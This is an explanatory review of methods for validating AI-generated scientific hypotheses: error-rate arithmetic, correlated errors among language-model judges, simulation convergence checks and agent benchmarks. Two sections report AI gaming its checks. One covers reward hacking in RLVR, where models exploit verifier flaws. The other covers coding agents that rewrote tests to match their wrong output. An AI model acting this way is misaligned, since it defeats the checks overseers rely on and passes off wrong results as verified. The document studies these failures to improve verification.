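# Validating machine-generated scientific hypotheses: simulation, formal proof and cross-referencing as filters, and how they fail

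## What it means to filter machine-generated hypotheses

A scientific hypothesis states how things in the world relate to each other, in a form that a test could show to be wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write hypotheses cheaply and in great numbers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that takes machine-learning projects from first idea to finished manuscript for about $15 a paper. Checking has not sped up to match. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes a bottleneck in which hypotheses pile up waiting for experts who can tell the sound ones from the merely plausible. By 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had a workshop, *AI for Science*, on how to judge claims when the ground truth (the correct answer, known independently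 of the check being tested) is late, costly or missing.

Researchers have responded by automating the checks as well. A filter here is any automated procedure that passes or rejects a claim before people rely on it. A claim is a hypothesis or finding stated precisely enough to be correct or incorrect. A filter can fail by passing an incorrect claim (a false positive) or by rejecting a correct one (a false negative).

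### One hypothesis, from output to accepted finding

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 to demonstrate POPPER, a system in which language models design and run tests of a hypothesis. ZAP70 encodes an enzyme inside T cells, a type of white blood cell, and interleukin-2 is a protein T cells release that makes them multiply.

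The sentence is too vague to check as a language model would first write it. Huang and colleagues define a hypothesis as a relationship between variables in some context, but the sentence gives no context, and "regulates" could mean several things. A usable version might be "In human T cells, switching off ZAP70 changes how much interleukin-2 the cells release." This rewriting can introduce errors, and every later filter tests only the rewritten version.

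Checks that take little effort usually come early. A program can search papers and gene databases for statements that support the claim, contradict it or already contain it. A paper that already reports the link makes the claim more believable but less worth announcing. Statistical tests on existing data are nearly as easy. If the two genes were unrelated, their activity should not rise and fall together across tissues, and public datasets are good enough to check this. POPPER ran a sequence of such tests on the ZAP70 hypothesis.

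A simulation would instead use equations for the chain of reactions from the T cell's surface to the interleukin-2 gene, which a computer would solve once with ZAP70 and once without. The result depends heavily on which reactions the modeller included.

Machine-checked proof is the least useful filter for this claim. A proof assistant is software that checks, line by line, whether a proof follows from stated axioms. Cornelio and colleagues point out that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms, so the software could confirm only that the claim follows from the assumptions its user entered. Such proof would matter most for a conjecture about prime numbers.

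Another language model might then read the claim and the evidence and give the claim a score. A claim that passes these filters goes to a laboratory, where people or robots silence ZAP70 in living T cells and measure the interleukin-2. That experiment is the closest thing available to ground truth, but biologists would still want a second laboratory to repeat it before treating the link as established.

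### What share of the survivors is correct

How much a pass is worth depends partly on the filter's error rates and partly on the base rate, which is the share of correct claims among all the claims submitted. Call the base rate $b$. Let $t$ be the share of correct claims that pass, and $f$ the share of incorrect claims that pass, known as the false positive rate. Out of $N$ claims, $bN$ are correct and $tbN$ of those get through, while $f(1-b)N$ incorrect ones get through with them. So

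$$\text{share of passes that are correct}=\frac{t\,b}{t\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a language model produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and a filter passes 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Then 18 true and 49 false hypotheses pass, so only about 27% of the hypotheses that pass are true.

The remaining 73% is the false discovery rate, the expected share of incorrect claims among those that pass. It is easy to confuse with the 5% false positive rate, since both can be described as "how often the filter is wrong". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), on testing the programs that grade language models' answers, gives the standard definition of the false positive rate as incorrect outputs that pass, divided by all incorrect outputs. Someone assessing the 67 survivors needs the false discovery rate, which divides by all the claims that pass.

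The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before filtering, the odds that a hypothesis is true are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The filter multiplies them by $t/f$, here 18, which gives 18 to 49. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, base their account of AI-made false positives on $t/f$. They stress that nearly all of the possible improvement comes from lowering $f$, because $t$ cannot rise above 1. In this example, raising $t$ from 90% to 100% lifts the share of correct survivors from 27% to 29%, while cutting $f$ from 5% to 1% lifts it to 65%.

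If too few of the tested hypotheses are true, most of those that pass a filter will be false. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) puts the threshold for this base rate at $f/(t+f)$, where $f$ is the false positive rate and $t$ is the chance of detecting a real effect. For a conventional statistical test with a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, the threshold is 5.9%. It rises to 12.5% if the chance of detection is only 35%. False positives can outnumber true ones without any misconduct. The paper estimates that the candidate-gene literature, in which researchers tested hand-picked genes for links to traits and diseases, produced nearly five false positives for every true one.

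There is no general figure for the base rate, the share of a language model's hypotheses that are correct, because measuring it requires ground truth for the whole pool, including the rejects. Mathematics offers some hints. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The systems solved five, and about 3% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had ended in a claimed solution, about 64% of the solutions passed by the filter in the example would have been wrong. The benchmark avoided this by accepting only formally verified proofs. With a false positive rate of, say, one in a thousand, 97% of passes at the same base rate would be correct.

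*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an earlier project that screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled "open" and counted 13 as addressed. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, and the other five looked new. The survey warns against treating 13 in 700 as a success rate, partly because nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open.

### Adding a second filter

An obvious remedy is to filter twice. If the second filter has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, it multiplies the odds by 18 again. About 16 true and 2.5 false hypotheses survive, so 87% of the survivors are correct, though the second filter also rejects about two more true hypotheses. Errors are independent if a false hypothesis that passes the first filter is no more likely than other false ones to pass the second, and a true hypothesis that the first filter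 rejects is no more likely than other true ones to be rejected by the second. If the two filters make exactly the same errors, the same 67 hypotheses pass both, and the share that is correct does not improve.

Real filters fall somewhere between, and the best measurements come from panels of language models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 human annotators as ground truth. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous it was right 90.9% of the time; independent judges of the same quality would have reached 99.99%. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent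 number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five small open models with two prompts each. They found a correlation of 0.21 among the resulting ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. These models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

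The worked example can use those two correlations directly. If each filter passes a share $f$ of the false hypotheses and the correlation is $\rho$, a share $f^2+\rho f(1-f)$ of the false hypotheses passes both filters. Replacing $f$ with $t$ gives the share for true hypotheses.

| | True | False | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Pass one filter | 18 | 49 | 27% |
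| Pass two, independent errors | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Pass two, correlation 0.21 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 58% |
| Pass two, correlation 0.56 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 38% |
| Pass two, identical errors | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The correlations come from judges choosing between pairs of chatbot answers, so the middle rows are an illustration, not a forecast for biology. Still, a correlation of only 0.21 removes about half of the gain the second filter would have provided.

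It is less clear what would make the errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared mistakes among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which suggests using models from different developers. But Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies were about as correlated as strong models from one company. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled their effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The three strongest models voting on their own were still slightly more accurate than the mixture (93.3% against 91.5%), so independence isn't the only thing to optimise. For the ZAP70 claim, it is probably better to combine filters that draw on different information. A test on tissue data and a measurement in living cells have fewer ways to fail together than two language models trained on the same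 papers.

### When the generator adapts to the filter

The value of $f$ depends on which incorrect claims the filter receives, although the arithmetic above treats it as a fixed property of the filter. The 5% comes from running the filter on a sample of incorrect claims, and it holds for claims like those. A generator that can try again, or that learns from the filter's verdicts, will produce claims unlike those in the sample.

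Retrying is the simpler case. Suppose the pipeline may rework each hypothesis 20 times, with a new dataset or analysis each time, and keeps the best result. If the attempts are independent, a false hypothesis passes with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Practically all 20 true hypotheses pass, along with about 629 false ones, so the share of correct survivors drops to 3%, barely above the base rate. Kamitani and Shirakawa apply the same formula to human researchers who try many analyses and report one. On their account, generative AI changes the situation because extra attempts now take almost no effort.

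Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when a model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. Because some wrong programs pass, accuracy has an upper limit that more computing cannot raise, and the best number of attempts was often below ten. They also found that wrong programs from weaker models passed the tests more often, so the same tests had different false positive rates for different models, even without any model being trained against them.

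Training a model on a filter's verdicts can amplify the filter's errors. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program (the verifier) checks a model's answers, and training makes the accepted kinds of answer more likely. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows a language model's reward rising under such training while its correctness falls. On medical and science questions, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the reward from the training verifier with the reward from a separate reference panel. With a weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less before levelling off. A stronger verifier narrowed the gap but did not close it.

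*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests fairly directly whether a low false positive rate, measured in advance, predicts the damage a verifier's errors will do. Its verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer for each of 64 questions, so the measured rate stayed the same while the number of questions sharing the same wrong answer varied. The more questions shared it, the more the trained model exploited it, because a habit learned on one question also worked on the others. Giving each question its own copy of the model removed the effect.

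Some flaws stay harmless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which brings together several studies, reports that a model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, while a flaw triggered by the word "python" cut a model's rate of correct first answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. To exploit a flaw, the model has to come across the trigger and be reliably rewarded for using it. A measured error rate of 5% doesn't show whether either condition holds, so anyone relying on it has to measure again, against ground truth, on what the generator produces after selection or training.

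### From logged experiments to open-ended systems

Machines proposed hypotheses long before language models did, and the early ones were subject to strong checks. DENDRAL, a program from the 1960s, worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes a later machine, Adam, that also ran its own experiments. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to guess which genes encode certain enzymes, then grew yeast strains lacking those genes and compared their growth with normal yeast. According to *Representation of research hypotheses*, it could start about 1,000 experiments a day. It tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. At that base rate of 60%, 96% of the hypotheses that passed the 5% filter from the example would be correct.

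Adam still got one of the 20 wrong. Its experiments supported the hypothesis that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The gene turned out to encode part of a protein kinase, which helps regulate metabolism and could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model contained no kinases, so Adam could not propose that explanation. The team could retrace what had happened because Adam's records linked more than 10,000 items, from hypotheses to single observations. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* describes such records as a by-product of how robot scientists work.

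*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which pairs a language model as the source of ideas with a strict check. The model writes short programs. An evaluator runs each one, scores its output and discards any that crash or give an invalid answer, and the best programs go back to the model as examples to improve on. One target was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points on a certain grid with no three in a line. After around a million samples, FunSearch had found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Almost all of the samples were useless, but this didn't matter because a computer can check whether three points line up, which made the false positive rate effectively zero. At a rate of 5%, the team would have had to sort through about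 50,000 bad results that had passed the check.

Open-ended "AI scientists" do without that kind of evaluator so that they can cover a wider range of topics. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of The AI Scientist, which picks its own topics in machine learning, runs experiments, writes the paper and passes it to an automated reviewer. On papers submitted to a 2025 conference, the reviewer accepted 52% of those that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. A pass from the reviewer therefore multiplies the odds that the conference accepted a paper by about 1.6, compared with 18 for the filter in the worked example. Conference decisions are an unreliable proxy for truth, however, and human reviewers in an earlier experiment managed only about 2.8 by the same measure. Of three AI-written papers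 that the team picked by hand from a larger output, one scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop that took 70% of submissions.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, published in August 2026, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues surveyed the papers and public code of 24 runnable systems of this kind, most of them built on language models. Code is available for 20 of them (83%), but the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a particular run are available for only nine (38%). Only nine have any reported method for checking that a finding is new. For a third of the systems, there is no disclosure of how the reported results were chosen, so readers can't tell how many attempts lie behind a success.

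These percentages are rough. One person did the main labelling. A second person labelled ten of the systems from their abstracts alone and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released materials, but on only 60% for novelty checks and 50% for autonomy. The gap between code and traces is therefore more reliable than the novelty figure. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs.

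## Testing a hypothesis by simulation: from claim to converged result

FunSearch could test each of its answers exactly, but claims about heat, fluids or structures have no such test. The nearest substitute is to solve the equations physicists already use in these areas and see whether the claim holds in the solution.

A simulation test can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own check. Numerical verification checks that the simulation solves its equations accurately. Model validation checks that those equations describe the real system well enough for the claim, usually by comparing the results with experiments. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) makes the same distinction. A simulator that leaves out a real effect can still pass numerical verification. But verification needs no laboratory, so software agents can do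 it on their own.

### From the claim to a grid

Suppose a language model proposes that a certain copper plate will keep a computer chip below its temperature limit. Someone has to turn this claim into a number, such as the chip's peak temperature rise divided by the largest rise allowed. The claim holds if this ratio is below 1.

Claims about causes need two runs. Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026), in *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, change one parameter or assumption of a simulator, $\phi$, and compare the average output $y$:

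$$\text{effect of }\phi=\mathbb{E}_{\phi=\phi_2}[y]-\mathbb{E}_{\phi=\phi_1}[y]$$

Solving the T-cell equations with and without ZAP70 is a comparison of this kind. It is meaningful only if the numerical error in the two runs is smaller than the difference between their results.

The next step is to write down the equations. Once the temperature $T$ in the plate has settled, it obeys $\nabla^2 T=0$, which means that as much heat leaves any small region as enters it. Many temperature patterns satisfy this equation, so boundary conditions are needed to determine one. Here the chip delivers a known amount of heat through the middle of the top face, coolant holds the bottom face at a fixed temperature, and no heat crosses the rest of the surface.

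A computer cannot store the temperature at infinitely many points, so the program lays a grid of spacing $h$ over the plate and replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring points. This step is called discretisation. In one direction,

$$\frac{T(x+h)-2T(x)+T(x-h)}{h^2}=T''(x)+\frac{h^2}{12}T''''(x)+\dots$$

The terms after $T''$ are the error. Halving $h$ cuts the largest of them to a quarter, so the scheme has a theoretical order of 2. Writing the formula at every grid point gives a large set of simultaneous equations, which the solver solves for the temperatures. If the ratio is 0.97, the claim seems to hold, provided the grid error is smaller than 0.03.

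### Well-posedness, convergence and error bounds

A problem is well-posed if it has a solution, has only one, and responds to small changes in its data with small changes in the solution. The plate problem has no solution if someone leaves out the coolant, because heat keeps arriving but cannot leave, so the temperature never settles. If heat leaves at a fixed rate but the temperature isn't set anywhere, there are infinitely many solutions, because adding ten degrees everywhere gives another one. Calculating yesterday's temperatures from today's fails the third condition, because tiny measurement errors grow enormously. A solver may return smooth, plausible numbers in all of these cases.

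Convergence means that the numerical solution approaches the exact one as the grid gets finer. An accurate formula for the derivatives does not guarantee it. The simplest step-by-step method for heat flow in one dimension is stable only if the time step is at most $h^2/(2\alpha)$, where $h$ is the grid spacing and $\alpha$ measures how fast heat spreads. With longer steps, rounding errors grow until they overwhelm the solution. Halving the grid spacing therefore cuts the longest stable time step to a quarter, so refining the grid without shortening the time step can make a stable simulation unstable.

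An error bound is a number that the error of a particular run cannot exceed. Convergence is weaker, because it concerns what happens on ever finer grids and leaves open how large the error is on the grid actually used. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, uses a standard bound for calculations with several steps:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}\le\sum_k L_k\,\varepsilon_k$$

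Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the error made in step $k$, and $L_k$ is the largest factor by which later steps can amplify it. If some $L_k$ is huge, the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful.

### A grid-refinement example

Practitioners often settle for an estimate of the error, which they get by repeating the run on finer grids. Suppose three grids, each twice as fine as the one before, give ratios of 0.97, 0.9925 and 0.998125. If the error is roughly $Ch^p$, each change should be $2^p$ times smaller than the previous one, so the observed order is

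$$p=\log_2\frac{0.9925-0.97}{0.998125-0.9925}=\log_2\frac{0.0225}{0.005625}=2$$

This matches the theoretical order. The same assumption gives an estimate of the result on an infinitely fine grid, known as Richardson extrapolation:

$$0.998125+\frac{0.005625}{2^2-1}=1.0$$

The chip is below its limit in all three runs, but the extrapolated value is exactly at the limit. The grid convergence index, a common way to report the uncertainty, multiplies the estimated remaining error by a safety factor. With the usual factor of 1.25, the finest grid gives 0.9981 ± 0.0023. That range includes the limit, 1, so the simulation doesn't support the claim.

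An observed order far from the theoretical one shows that something is wrong but does not identify the cause. The code may contain a mistake, such as a less accurate boundary formula that lowers the order to 1. The grid may still be too coarse for the error to follow $Ch^p$, or the solution may have a sharp corner that the scheme handles badly. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) tested its reference solver against a known solution and reports an order of −0.06 where theory predicted 2. The errors grew as the grid got finer, even away from the boundary. A later set of grids gave 2.30 and then 1.99, which suggests that only the coarsest grid was inadequate.

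Automated versions of this check can be much weaker. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak et al., 2026) describes an agent system that takes fluid-dynamics projects from topic to manuscript. The system repeats a run on a grid about 10% finer near walls and 5% finer elsewhere, and does a full refinement analysis only if a result changes by more than 5%. In a second-order scheme, shrinking every cell by 10% removes only 19% of the error, so a result could be 26% off and still change by less than 5%. In the chip example, the coarsest result would move from 0.97 to about 0.976 and pass.

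The system also uses a vision-language model to inspect images of the flow. It caught 14 of the 16 faults that Somasekharan and colleagues had planted, but only two of the four that involved stopping a run before it converged. The system was still more careful than two general-purpose AI scientists, which ranked turbulence models on the same tasks without checking the grid.

### Smooth convergence to a wrong answer

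Suppose the input file for the chip simulation lists copper's conductivity as twice its real value. This halves every computed temperature rise, so the three grids give 0.485, 0.49625 and 0.4990625. The observed order is still 2, and the extrapolated value is 0.5. Refinement only compares the program's results with each other, so it cannot reveal an error that is the same on every grid.

Errors of this kind are common in simulations that language models write. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 220 requests for simulations in MOOSE, a widely used simulation platform. Of the input files that ran, 41–60% described a different problem from the expert's reference file, most often because of a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. The figure was 68% for GPT-6 Sol, a newer model that first wrote down what it intended to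 simulate. Of 63 files that described the wrong problem, 56 gave results more than 1% off, compared with 6 of 48 files that matched the reference on every check.

Song and colleagues found the mistakes without running a solver. Each object in a MOOSE file adds a known term to the equations, so a program can reconstruct the equations from the file and compare them with the intended ones. When the team altered the physics of the expert files in 1,313 ways, the program flagged 1,286 of the changes, marked the other 27 as uncheckable, and accepted none.

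When the equations are harder to read off, testers usually use the method of manufactured solutions. The tester picks a solution, such as $T=\sin(\pi x)$, puts it into the intended equation, and works out the extra heat source needed to make it exact. The program then solves the problem with that source added. Because the tester knows the exact answer, they can measure the error on each grid. If the code has left out a term, the error stops shrinking as the grid is refined. *ADACT* (2026), on controlling heat in computer hardware, reports errors that fell about fourfold with each doubling of the grid, as a second-order scheme requires. According to *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, agents were writing manufactured solutions and running the convergence studies themselves by August 2026.

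The method tests code, so it can miss a wrong conductivity typed into an input file. It also fails if the person deriving the extra source term misreads the equation in the same way as the programmer. *FrFNO* (2026), on a neural network for solving equations, guards against this with a second, independently written solver, which agreed with the first to within about $10^{-14}$.

### The Judge Agent study

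Yang tests how much these classical checks achieve when software applies them automatically. A language model turns a scientist's request into a specification that lists the domain, equations, boundary and initial conditions, quantities to compute and tolerance. The Judge Agent checks the specification, another agent writes and runs the solver, and the Judge Agent then checks the result. Yang counts a result as a silent failure if it looks correct and comes without a warning but differs from an expert's solution by more than the tolerance for its field.

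The 134 test cases cover 12 domains. Without the Judge, 56 of them (42%) ended in silent failure. Checks before the solver ran caught 48 of the 56. Checks after it ran, on things like conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits, caught six more. That left two, or 1.5% of all cases. Two out of 56 is a false positive rate of about 4%, close to the 5% of the hypothetical filter described earlier.

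To see which checks did the work, Yang removed them one at a time on 72 tasks from outside scientists.

| Checks in use | Tasks solved, of 72 |
|---|---|
| All | 64 |
| All except well-posedness and stability | 50 |
| All except boundary and initial conditions | 56 |
| All except consistency of units | 60 |
| All except classification of the problem | 62 |
| All except estimated computing cost | 64 |
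| None | 38 |

Removing the checks on the finished result also left the count at 64, but six more solutions with physically wrong features got through.

Both remaining failures occurred near bifurcations, where one solution splits into several. A column under a light load stays straight. Above a critical load, the straight shape still satisfies the equations, but a real column bows to one side. A solver can compute the straight solution very accurately and still give the wrong answer. Near the critical load, the amplification factor $L_k$ grows without limit, so the error bound does not help either. Yang suggests solving again with slightly different parameters and flagging large jumps, but has not tested this.

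The 1.5% is probably too optimistic. Yang's list of adversarial inputs includes three that the final checks missed, not two. The 134 cases also include 12 problems that Yang used to design the checks and 50 inputs written to test the system's limits, so they are not a sample of ordinary work. The 72 outside tasks are better evidence, and the success rate on them rose from 53% to 89%. Of the eight tasks that the full system did not solve, it rightly rejected three as ill-posed and gave a wrong answer on one. The other four were ambiguous requests or ran out of memory. Yang is the sole author and founded the company that develops the system, although an independent coordinator collected the tasks before any of them ran.

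The error bounds also depend on the specification, which a language model writes. The model got the equations wrong for four of 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests.

### When the author of the code writes the tests

Many coding agents write a program, write tests for it, and submit it once the tests pass, with no separate judge. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method that divides an object into small pieces and approximates the solution on each. Six models attempted every task five times in each of two agent set-ups. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27%) failed an independent evaluation, although the agents had done some checking of their own on all 249.

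Self-testing still helped. Averaged over the six models, 59% of programs were correct when the model wrote them in one go without running anything. With testing and revision, 70% of attempts succeeded in one set-up and 63% in the other.

Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in the agents' checks into six categories. A case can fall into several.

| Weakness | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
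| Tests cover too few situations | 182 (73.1%) | The agent tested only a perfect cube; the program failed on a distorted mesh |
| Checks are too general | 175 (70.3%) | The agent took a symmetric stiffness matrix as a sign that the program was correct |
| Code and reference calculation share an error | 71 (28.5%) | The agent misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
| Agent changes the test to fit the result | 30 (12.0%) | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
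| Agent changes the code after testing | 15 (6.0%) | A late edit produced negative values for accumulated plastic strain |
| Tests are too lenient | 11 (4.4%) | The tolerance was larger than the expected displacement, so zero would have passed |

The counts are approximate, because language models assigned the labels. Three of them agreed on the full set of labels in only 104 cases, and a fourth decided the rest. The percentages also cover only failures, because nobody labelled the 677 correct programs, whose tests may have been just as poor.

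Shared errors are the hardest of these problems to fix by testing more. A test compares a program's output with an expected value, and if the author has misunderstood the task, both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose that 10 of 100 faulty programs are wrong because the author misunderstood the task, and 90 because of slips such as a wrong sign. The author's tests might eventually catch all 90 slips, but the other 10 programs will keep passing however many tests the author adds. An author who controls both the program and the test can also make them agree by editing the test, as happened in 30 cases.

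A more exact checker doesn't help if it relies on the model's misunderstanding of the request. Song and colleagues had their program compare each model's code with the model's own reading of the request, then gave the model a report of the differences so it could repair the code. Three of the seven models did significantly worse with this report than when they checked their own work, often because they changed correct code to match their misreading. When Song and colleagues corrected the readings, the report helped all three.

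Having different models write and test the program is a partial remedy. In a small trial by Hamdi and colleagues, one model wrote the program, and another, which saw the task but not the source code, wrote tests and decided when to submit. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1's first program matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about 11 decimal places. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes and found two errors that had not shown up under uniform stretching.

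With Astra writing and Fable testing, 79 of 85 programs were correct (93%), compared with 82% when Astra worked alone in a single attempt. With the roles reversed, 88% were correct, barely above Fable's 87% alone. Hamdi and colleagues did not run either model as its own tester, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from using a separate model as tester and how much from being able to run and revise the code.

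Fifteen of the 16 wrong programs that the testers approved came from two tasks that required the formulas for the same triangular plate element. Both models had scored 100% at writing tests for that element in a separate exercise, but that score only measured whether their tests accepted a correct program and rejected a few planted faults.

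## When the simulator leaves out part of reality

A simulation can pass every convergence check and still support a false claim. The simplest cause is that the simulator leaves out a real effect that matters to the claim. A correct result can also come with a wrong explanation, because different mechanisms may give the same number under the few conditions tested. And when a program searches thousands of candidates for the best score, the simulator's errors have often inflated the winner's score.

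### A good fit with the wrong conductivity

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests how AI agents cope when a simulator leaves out some of the physics. The agent has to measure the thermal properties of a plate of unknown material. A heater warms the front of the plate and air cools the back. The agent starts with temperature readings from one experiment and a simulator of heat flow through the plate. It may design up to four more experiments, choosing the heater power, duration and thermometer positions.

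The agent then fits the simulator to the readings by adjusting its parameters until the simulated temperatures match the measured ones as closely as possible. It reports the plate's conductivity, its heat capacity and how fast the back loses heat to the air, each with a range that it estimates has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

In the missing-physics tasks, the plate has a feature that the simulator lacks, and the agent isn't told. The feature may be a glued joint, conductivity that changes with temperature, a front that radiates heat, or sides that leak heat. Other tasks have different traps, such as a grid that is too coarse. About 30% of tasks have no trap, so an agent cannot do well by distrusting everything. The "real" plate is also a simulation, with a finer grid and the extra effect included, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly.

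One practice task has a plate with a glued joint. The simulator's best fit looks nearly perfect, but its conductivity is 12% too low. The joint resists the flow of heat, and a simulator of a one-piece plate can account for that mainly by making the whole material conduct less well. Once the temperatures have settled, resistances in series add up. For a plate of thickness $L$ and conductivity $k$, with a joint of resistance $R$, the fitted conductivity would satisfy

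$$\frac{L}{k_{\text{fit}}}=\frac{L}{k}+R$$

Leaving out a joint that adds about 14% to the plate's own resistance is enough to produce a 12% error. A finer grid would give the same wrong answer more precisely. The small differences between the fit and the readings are a clue that the simulator is incomplete. They follow a pattern and reach about 25 times the thermometer noise, whereas with a complete simulator they would be random and about as large as the noise.

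Weston and colleagues grade each range with a standard interval score. If $l$ and $u$ are the base-10 logarithms of the ends of the range, and $y$ is the logarithm of the true value, then

$$\text{score}=(u-l)+40\max(l-y,\,0)+40\max(y-u,\,0)$$

A lower score is better. A wide range adds a little to the score, and a range that misses the truth adds 40 times the distance of the miss. On average, an agent scores best by reporting the range it believes.

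Another practice plate has a conductivity of 0.70 at room temperature, which rises as the plate heats up. Claude Opus 5.5's answer was 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The width of that range added 0.34 to its score and missing the true value added 2.32, for a total of 2.66, where lower is better. GPT-6 Astra's answer was 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72, and it scored 0.025. Even a range of 0.35 to 1.40, which is too wide to be useful, would have scored 0.60.

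The main comparison covers nine models on 38 missing-physics tasks, with three attempts at each. Coverage is how often the stated ranges contain the true value, so an agent that states its uncertainty accurately should have coverage of about 95%. In the table, a gentle experiment is one that uses at most half the heater power of the first.

| Model, default settings | Coverage | Named the missing effect | Ran a gentle experiment | Used a single dataset for its answer |
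|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 42% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 7% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 3% | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 14% | 31% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 0% | 28% | 1% |

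On the control tasks, where the simulator was adequate, every model had a coverage of at least 88%, so the models can produce sensible ranges. But when the simulator is wrong, most of them fail to detect the error and act on it.

The agents also had to predict a measurement at three times the heater power and duration they were allowed to use. On the missing-physics tasks, the current Claude models and Astra always got this right within their stated ranges. Opus would therefore have passed a comparison with experiment even though its conductivity estimate was typically 17% off, probably because its wrong parameters made up for the missing effect. Agreement with measured temperatures supports a model's temperature predictions much more than its estimates of the plate's material properties.

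### Measuring where the simulator is accurate

Astra and Fable succeeded by designing experiments in which the missing effect hardly mattered, not by giving wider ranges. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, and its ranges were no wider than Opus's.

If conductivity changes with temperature, the agent can heat the plate gently to keep it close to room temperature, where the simulator's assumption of constant conductivity is nearly true. If heat escapes through the sides, the agent can run a short experiment that ends before much is lost. Thermometers inside the plate can locate a joint by showing where the temperature drops suddenly, and the agent can then measure the conductivity of the material on either side. Astra usually based its final answer on one dataset that the simulator fitted to within 1.4 times the noise. Opus tended to pool all its data, including data the simulator couldn't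 fit, and its typical misfit was 21 times the noise. On the plate with a conductivity of 0.70, Opus could have got 0.71 by extending the line through its own two fits down to zero heating.

Designing around the missing effect mattered more than naming it. When Opus correctly named the effect, its ranges contained the truth only 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained it 82% of the time even when Astra did not name the effect.

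When Weston and colleagues told the three Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges because the simulator might be wrong, nothing changed. Describing Astra's strategy to them improved their interval scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but coverage barely changed because the ranges shrank along with the errors. With that description, Opus and Sonnet nearly solved the tasks with temperature-dependent conductivity, where an agent only needs to know to heat gently. The description did not help with joints or heat loss through the sides.

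More reasoning helped these models a great deal. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Opus's output grew from about 3,500 to 47,000 tokens per task, its coverage rose from 62% to 97%, and its score became 28 times better. At the highest setting, Sonnet 5.5 reached 89% coverage and Haiku 5.5 90%. Opus improved mainly by working out which of its existing data to trust, but it still ran gentle experiments much less often than Astra. Longer output alone is not enough, though. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default and had 38% coverage, and Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse gained nothing detectable from their highest settings.

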